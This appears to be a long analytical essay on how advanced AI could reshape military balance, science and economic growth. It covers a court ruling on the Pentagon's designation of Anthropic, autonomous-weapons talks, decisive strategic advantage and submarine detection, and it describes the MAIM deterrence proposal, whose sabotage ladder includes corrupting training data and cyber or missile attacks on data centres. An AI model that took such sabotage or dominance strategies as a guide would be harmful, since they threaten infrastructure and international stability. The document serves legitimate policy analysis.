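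On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

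The ruling makes it riskier for a company to set conditions on military use, but it has little effect on whether the United States builds autonomous weapons. A drone that recognises tanks doesn't need a general language model, so the Pentagon can get the software elsewhere. A developer's limits have more effect on work that does need general AI, such as searching the communications of a whole population.

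### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The latest meeting, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The countries agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding.

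The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest that governments be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did so with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most of the world joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from using them, but it would not bind the countries that build the most advanced ones.

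### From a lead in AI to military dominance

People who expect superintelligence worry less about any particular weapon than about which country leads in AI research. They think the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate all its rivals militarily and economically. Amadori and colleagues add that the leader could then use or threaten force to stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent. The argument has four steps, and each depends on the one before.

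| Step | Why it might happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | It can do everything that human researchers do | Experiments and research judgement remain bottlenecks |
| The leader's advantage lasts | Faster research widens the gap | Rivals steal the methods, or progress slows and they catch up |
| The leader gets new weapons or defences | AI invents them quickly | Testing and production take years |
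| The leader neutralises its rivals' nuclear forces | It can find or intercept every weapon | A few weapons survive |

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed supports the first step in this chain, but people still direct that research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI took over the research completely, even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A country that reached that speed six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before the rival's own speedup began.

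The lead would last only if rivals couldn't copy the results. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Diminishing returns could also shorten the lead, because the leader would slow down when it reached the hardest problems while its rivals were still solving easier ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of new weapon. One, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, would let a state overpower its rivals without disabling their nuclear forces. The other would cancel nuclear deterrence by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by intercepting every missile. Both would need more than a good design. For example, a state would have to build a network of underwater sensors, place it across an ocean and keep it working, which could take years unless robot production also grew explosively.

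### Finding missile submarines

Missile submarines can stay hidden underwater for months, so a country that launched a surprise nuclear attack would have to expect retaliation from them. The chance that at least one survives depends on how many are at sea and how likely the attacker is to destroy each one. If p is the chance of destroying any given submarine, n is the number at sea and the attacks succeed or fail independently, then

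chance that at least one survives = 1 − p^n

| Chance of destroying each submarine | If 1 is at sea | If 4 are at sea | If 10 are at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack. A leader who could destroy each of ten submarines with 99 per cent certainty would still face about a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. This calculation may overstate the chance of retaliation because it treats each submarine's survival as independent, and a sensor that could find one submarine might well find them all. Countries with only one or two submarines at sea are also much more vulnerable.

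No known technology comes close to 99 per cent. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI analysis of sounds picked up by underwater microphones offers a real improvement, and the gain is incremental. Sanchez concludes that today's hard-to-find submarines face no meaningful threat in the near term.

Submarines' reactors also emit antineutrinos, which no shield can stop. These particles could reveal a submarine's location, but they are hard to detect because they pass through detectors almost as easily as through seawater. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) describes an earlier study of detection in the open ocean as "rather negative", but revisits the question because detectors have improved.

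These findings cover technologies that people can already describe, while the dominance argument concerns ones that a superintelligence might invent. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), an account of an OpenAI paper, considers what would happen if AI greatly accelerated science. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In that case, before the last one began its first patrol, science could be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired. If those advances included better submarine detection, a navy couldn't replace its submarines quickly enough.

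In a paper that Rendall and colleagues cite, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. A country that feared detection could make its submarines quieter, deploy decoys or interfere with the sensors. The attacker could practise tracking submarines in peacetime but could never rehearse destroying all of them at once.

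AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker and will lose the competition. AI could reverse this by making interceptors more than ten times cheaper, but only if missiles and decoys did not also become cheaper. A large gap in AI and industry between the two sides would make such a reversal more likely.

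LawAI concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, counters that nuclear weapons would only give countries without comparable AI more time. The evidence favours LawAI for now, since no one has shown a way to find nuclear-armed submarines. No one can forecast whether it would still favour LawAI after decades' worth of discoveries in a few years.

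Fear of losing nuclear forces could do harm long before anyone could destroy them. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. It might also tempt weaker states to let AI decide when to launch, much as the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with its "dead hand" system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident that they can retaliate have less reason to take such risks.

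### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, expect rival states to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. A superintelligence would threaten other countries whether its builder kept control of it or lost it, so they would have a reason to sabotage the project. If every government knew this, none would make a bid for dominance.

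Their ladder of possible actions starts with espionage. It rises to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, missile strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. They think cyberattacks would usually be enough, partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes sabotage easy to disguise. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, since it would take three to five times as long to build and spies or hackers could still get in.

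Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation but think governments should work to keep it stable. They recommend agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, placing large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

The proposal depends on noticing a bid for dominance in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would require each side to be sufficiently able to observe and disrupt the other's work. Satellites can spot a large data centre on land but can't show what its computers are doing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says satellites can't see a working data centre under the sea, though they might notice its construction. Underwater microphones could detect one if the geography were favourable and the country being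 monitored did not interfere.

Judging how fast a rival's research is progressing would be harder still. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much the company's research was accelerating. A foreign intelligence agency might have to decide whether to attack based on worse evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Such spying might reveal what researchers believe, but researchers disagree about how close they are.

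Escalation is the more serious objection. Earlier sabotage campaigns targeted the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, none of which could have responded with a large nuclear arsenal, whereas the United States and China both could. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over apparently harmless computing. They think that might change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then it might be too late for sabotage.

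*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the threat works only if governments believe rivals will carry it out. The threat is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make a dangerous project easier to run. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and that delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

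Delaying AGI might itself be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead. Successful sabotage would lengthen that period. MAIM therefore looks more plausible as a description of how frightened governments might behave than as a system they could rely on for decades.

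### Two kinds of arms control

If AI improves incrementally, the natural approach is to regulate a class of weapons. Governments could, for example, forbid machines that target people or require an operator who can call off an attack. Such rules have to cover many countries, because the necessary software is cheap and drones are easy to build. Compliance is also difficult to verify. A software update could allow a drone that previously needed permission to attack without it, and no inspector could see the change from outside.

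If AI follows the superintelligence trajectory, rules on weapons would not address the main danger, because the decisive weapon might not exist until the country that invented it was ready to use it. Governments would have to limit AI development itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that the workshop's recommendations included adopting arms control agreements that limit AI's role in key military decisions, and preventing any country from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

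A limit on AI development would need fewer participants, since only a few governments have authority over the most advanced AI companies. Large data centres are also easier to find than small drones. But those governments would give up far more, including medical and economic benefits, and each would have to trust that the others were not continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a voluntary halt would fail for this reason and that only the threat of sabotage would make governments accept inspections.

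An agreement to limit general AI would not remove the need for one on autonomous weapons, or vice versa. Even if all development of general AI stopped, armies could still build autonomous drones, because the narrow AI these drones need already exists.

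## Science

People who expect one country to turn a lead in AI into military dominance assume that AI will speed up science in general, not only AI research. How much AI can speed up a field depends largely on how scientists check their results. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a chemist has to make a molecule before measuring it, and a doctor testing a drug to prevent strokes has to wait to see which patients have one.

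| How scientists check the result | Examples | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or computation | A theorem, a faster algorithm | Computing power |
| Laboratory experiment | The shape of a protein, a new battery material | Equipment, materials and skilled hands |
| Long trial on people or the environment | A heart drug, the effect of a pesticide on a river | How long the effects take to appear |

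### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do researchers' thinking would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate the pace by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

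In MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold. AI's grows so fast because each year the same work takes about a tenth of the computation it took the year before, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's total research effort to match that of people within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They consider two cases for the ten years after that.

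| Yearly growth after AI matches human research effort | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| Increase in AI research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

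More research effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress, so they use a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 reflects that researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent of −2.4 reflects that new ideas become harder to find. When the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces only about a fifth of the growth rate.

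If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology in this model grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent. For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, and then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 as problems get harder. Over the decade, effort has to increase by 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times. Even in the conservative case, effort increases by far more than that, enough for over three hundred years' worth of progress.

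Research also needs laboratories, materials and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump has to be about 80-fold and the yearly growth about 57 per cent, which comes to roughly 7,000-fold over the decade. They allow for 10,000-fold. The conservative case still supplies a thousand times as much, going by their table. (Their text later gives ten billion for this case instead of ten million.)

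However, this result depends heavily on the model's assumption that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable version, in which extra researchers eventually do little but wait for experiments that must run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. This is still more than a tenfold rise, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

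Their main reply is that overall progress is an average, so slow fields don't hold back fast ones. They say there could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields advanced enough. They also expect AI to design much better experiments and get more out of old data. Treating progress as an average makes the forecast more plausible but less impressive, because most people who hear of a century of progress in a decade will assume it includes medicine.

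### Faster tools and slower understanding

On the incremental path, AI speeds up some steps in research while the others stay at their old pace. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, since no one would have worked so long on proteins that few people study. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that AlphaFold mainly gives a protein's final shape, while experiments can reveal other properties that matter for drugs.

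In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), a follow-up to their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed down. They think the limit is often how much scientists can understand, so using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth. AI could also help scientists hold on to a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding more circles to the planets' paths, a task AI would have done very well.

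MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that each researcher now achieves less, but they attribute this to new ideas getting harder to find and to duplicated work. If researchers achieve less partly because they can't keep up with what others publish, adding millions of AI researchers could bring less progress than the model predicts, at least while people still have to judge and use the results.

Two large studies give mixed evidence on whether AI narrows the questions that scientists ask. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5 per cent narrower range of topics. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is plentiful. The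 study can't show that AI caused the whole difference, and many of the papers it analysed used older, specialised methods.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found that researchers who had started using language models produced 24 to 89 per cent more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. These researchers also cited a more varied range of earlier work, which is evidence against a narrowing of research. But sophisticated writing was no longer a sign of good research, so reviewers had lost a quick way to judge a paper.

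### The results of 2026

In 2026 AI solved several famous problems whose answers a computer can check. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

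People chose the problem and set up the search. About 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that they took 88 hours. According to Mills's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

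Other people's ideas may have helped too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI on closely related problems. According to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), they extended a method developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections that the existing flow amplifies. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of this direction from their work. OpenAI said it had not accessed their data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models.

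On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the flow can break down even without an outside force. According to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof made heavy use of AI but followed a strategy that experts had expected, which was to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close to it.

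Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

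Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together for months. By his account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

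The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement matched the Riemann Hypothesis, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted it.

In theoretical computer science, AI refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could be substantially faster. The other hypothesis held that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of points.

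*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent by itself would save only about 1 per cent of the steps. The result matters because computer scientists had argued that many other problems were hard by assuming that these exponents could not be lowered, and those arguments no longer hold.

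*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. The calculations were well defined, so the test didn't measure whether AI could choose a good question, and none required an experiment.

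These results fit the superintelligence view much better than the incremental one in fields where a computer can check the answer, but they reveal little about fields that depend on laboratories or trials. Even a famous proof may have little practical effect. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather or climate, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience how well their methods work.

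### Checked but not understood

The Riemann proof is also the clearest example of a result that people can trust before they understand it. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read one. Tao considered it the least understood of the three proofs announced on 20 November.

De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a statement is true and gives them ideas to use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because no one could write a very long proof without understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think that AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and that a certified answer without an intelligible proof is not a real solution.

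A certificate is still more useful than this suggests. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally. AI may also be able to explain the proof, or build on it without waiting for people. But the checks can give readers false confidence in an explanation. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A correct Lean proof therefore would not show that the written proof is correct.

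Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter in September criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking results, crediting earlier work and passing on understanding.

Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rose from about 800 to 1,665 for 2027. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits authors to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining each one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would predict this increase, but it doesn't show that progress has slowed, since some of the extra papers may be very good. Unless the number of reviewers also doubles, each paper will get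 about half as much of their time.

### Twelve years to develop a drug

Drug development depends on all three kinds of checking. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, and AI makes the discovery stage 100 times faster.

| Stage | Now | With near-instant discovery | With faster tests, trials and review too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4 years | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
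| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Trials on people | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| **Total** | **12 years** | **About 8 years** | **About 4 years** |

Discovery takes up a third of the time, so under the bottleneck formula, making it 100 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1 / (2/3 + 1/300), or about 1.5. Even finding the molecule instantly would give a speedup of only about 1.5. Also halving the length of every later stage would make the whole process about three times faster, still far short of ten.

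The delay matters even more when each drug builds on the trial results of the last. If each generation of drugs takes twelve years, a century allows about eight. Even if discovery were nearly instant, trials would limit a decade to one generation. Medicine could then make a century's progress in a decade only if AI could learn from computation and laboratory work most of what people now learn from trials.

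The formula covers how long one drug takes but leaves out how many candidates succeed. If better design raised the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Companies could also test more candidates at once if they had enough patients and money. AI could therefore greatly improve medicine within a decade or two without shortening any trial.

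### What could shorten trials

Some trials are slow because they have too few patients. Suppose researchers need to see 200 heart attacks to tell whether a drug works, and 2 per cent of patients have one each year. A trial with 5,000 patients would take two years, while one with 20,000 would take six months. AI could help researchers run larger trials by finding suitable patients and processing their records. But a side effect that appears only after five years of treatment would still take at least five years to detect, however many patients enrolled.

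Researchers can also look for an early sign of benefit, such as lower blood pressure, instead of waiting for strokes or deaths, but these signs can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives, until a trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. AI might find more reliable early signs in medical records. Researchers would first have to test each sign against long-term results in a slow trial, but many later trials could then use it and finish quickly.

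Simulations could replace some tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. A good simulation could help researchers choose the right dose with fewer volunteers. It would be much less reliable for side effects that depend on biology nobody yet understands, because its designers couldn't have included that biology.

Regulators can save time too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pfizer and BioNTech developed a vaccine and won emergency authorisation in the United States within a year. They overlapped stages that are usually done one after another, and infections were so common that the main trial produced results within months. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even then, the regulator's advisers met almost a month after the companies announced the trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days'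 notice of such meetings.

The vaccine shows that development can be more than ten times faster than in the twelve-year example. But it relied on years of earlier research, and its benefits appeared within weeks of vaccination. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease over five years would be much harder to develop quickly, because without a reliable early sign of benefit, its trial would have to last about five years.

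## Production and economic growth

The American economy normally grows by about 2 per cent a year, and so doubles in about 35 years. On the incremental path, AI raises output by a few per cent over a decade. Many people who expect superintelligence think output could double every year or so once machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Economists disagree about whether slow steps will hold back the whole economy, the way trials limit how soon a new drug can reach patients.

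### Adding up the savings

Most incremental estimates use a rule that economists call Hulten's theorem:

gain in productivity = share of tasks that AI affects × average saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. For example, if AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all work by 20 per cent, productivity rises by about 2 per cent.

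The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known calculation of this kind. In Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6 per cent of tasks in the American economy within ten years, and that AI tools made businesses about 14 per cent more productive at such tasks. Multiplying these rounded figures gives a productivity gain of 0.64 per cent over the decade, close to Acemoglu's own total of 0.66 per cent, or about 0.06 per cent a year. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives the 0.66 per cent total as an upper limit.

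Acemoglu's method is still useful, but his inputs describe the chatbots of 2023. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will not improve for ten years. Later estimates mostly keep the method and change the inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite one by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

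Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 user conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average saving was 80 per cent. If the whole American economy adopted current models over ten years, savings of that size would add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or 1.1 points to the growth of total factor productivity. But Claude had no data on the time people spent checking and correcting its work afterwards, and controlled trials have usually found much smaller savings. Anthropic later lowered the 1.8-point estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks at which Claude fails.

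In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues distinguish between which tasks AI can help with and how often people use it for them. They multiply four numbers. Labour's share of national income is 0.6 in every scenario, and the table gives the other three numbers for the start of 2030.

| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | How often people use AI for them | Saving per use, on a logarithmic scale | Productivity gain by the formula | GDP, compared with no AI |
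|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (26% cheaper) | 0.7% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (36% cheaper) | 3.2% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (55% cheaper) | 14% | 32% higher |

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, rises by more than productivity because firms also buy more computers and other equipment when AI takes over work. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large changes, so the GDP figures come from a fuller model.

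The productivity gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, though no input differs by more than a factor of three. People who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore reach very different forecasts. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario.

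The American government still plans for an effect near the low end of estimates. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth and raise output by 1 per cent by 2036, according to the Canadian bank BMO. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that treating the recent rise in output per worker as lasting could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over a decade if the rise proves temporary.

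### When machines build machines

Today, a firm that doubles its machines can't double its output unless it also finds people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI and robots could do every job, factories could make new workers as well as new machines. The economy could then put much of its output into more factories and robots, which would increase output further.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to expand physical production in three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them in real time. Better workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving into physical work might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the human workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines take over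 production because they are faster to build.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robot economy could grow at first from figures for American manufacturing. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. If factories made only more buildings and equipment, replacing what they started with would take

5.4 / 2.6 = about 2.1 years

They think that very capable AI managers could shorten this considerably, and settle on a doubling time of about a year.

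| Doubling time | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (normal growth) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 1 year | 32 times | About 1,000 times |

This calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes them using government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He also finds that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out.

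Binder assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. But the number of robots couldn't double that quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a robot's price covers only the use of an existing factory, and rapid growth would require new ones. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, starting from today's economy.

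Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience, until the number of robots doubles in weeks or even days. They base this limit partly on how fast rats and fruit flies multiply. These animals show that physics allows such speeds, but they are very weak evidence that anyone could build an industrial economy that grows as fast.

Epoch AI studied the path to full automation with a model called *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent, a common definition of explosive growth, requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. With more cautious assumptions about investment and about how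 easily workers change jobs, growth is still 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

The model's short-term results are hard to believe. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and its standard version predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also leaves out slow adoption and the robots needed for manual work. They conclude only that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain, and the model doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

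### Weak links

The main objection is that the tasks AI can't do would be bottlenecks for the whole economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the scenarios for 2030, calls these tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

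Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same:

GDP afterwards / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another. When σ is below 1, every kind of work is essential.

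| Work that AI makes unlimited | Rise in GDP if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All intellectual work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Even infinite software would hardly change GDP, because people can use only so much of it without more houses, meals and nurses. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily plentiful things can replace scarce ones. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for their forecasts. The standard setting in GATE is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6, which helps to explain why it predicts much faster growth.

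Over time, AI would also automate more tasks and help invent better machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate this in two ways. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must break down before then.

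The model that economists cite against explosive growth can therefore produce it too, depending on how soon AI can do the last few tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. The historical record is not enough to settle this disagreement, and the data are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines had taken over in each period by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

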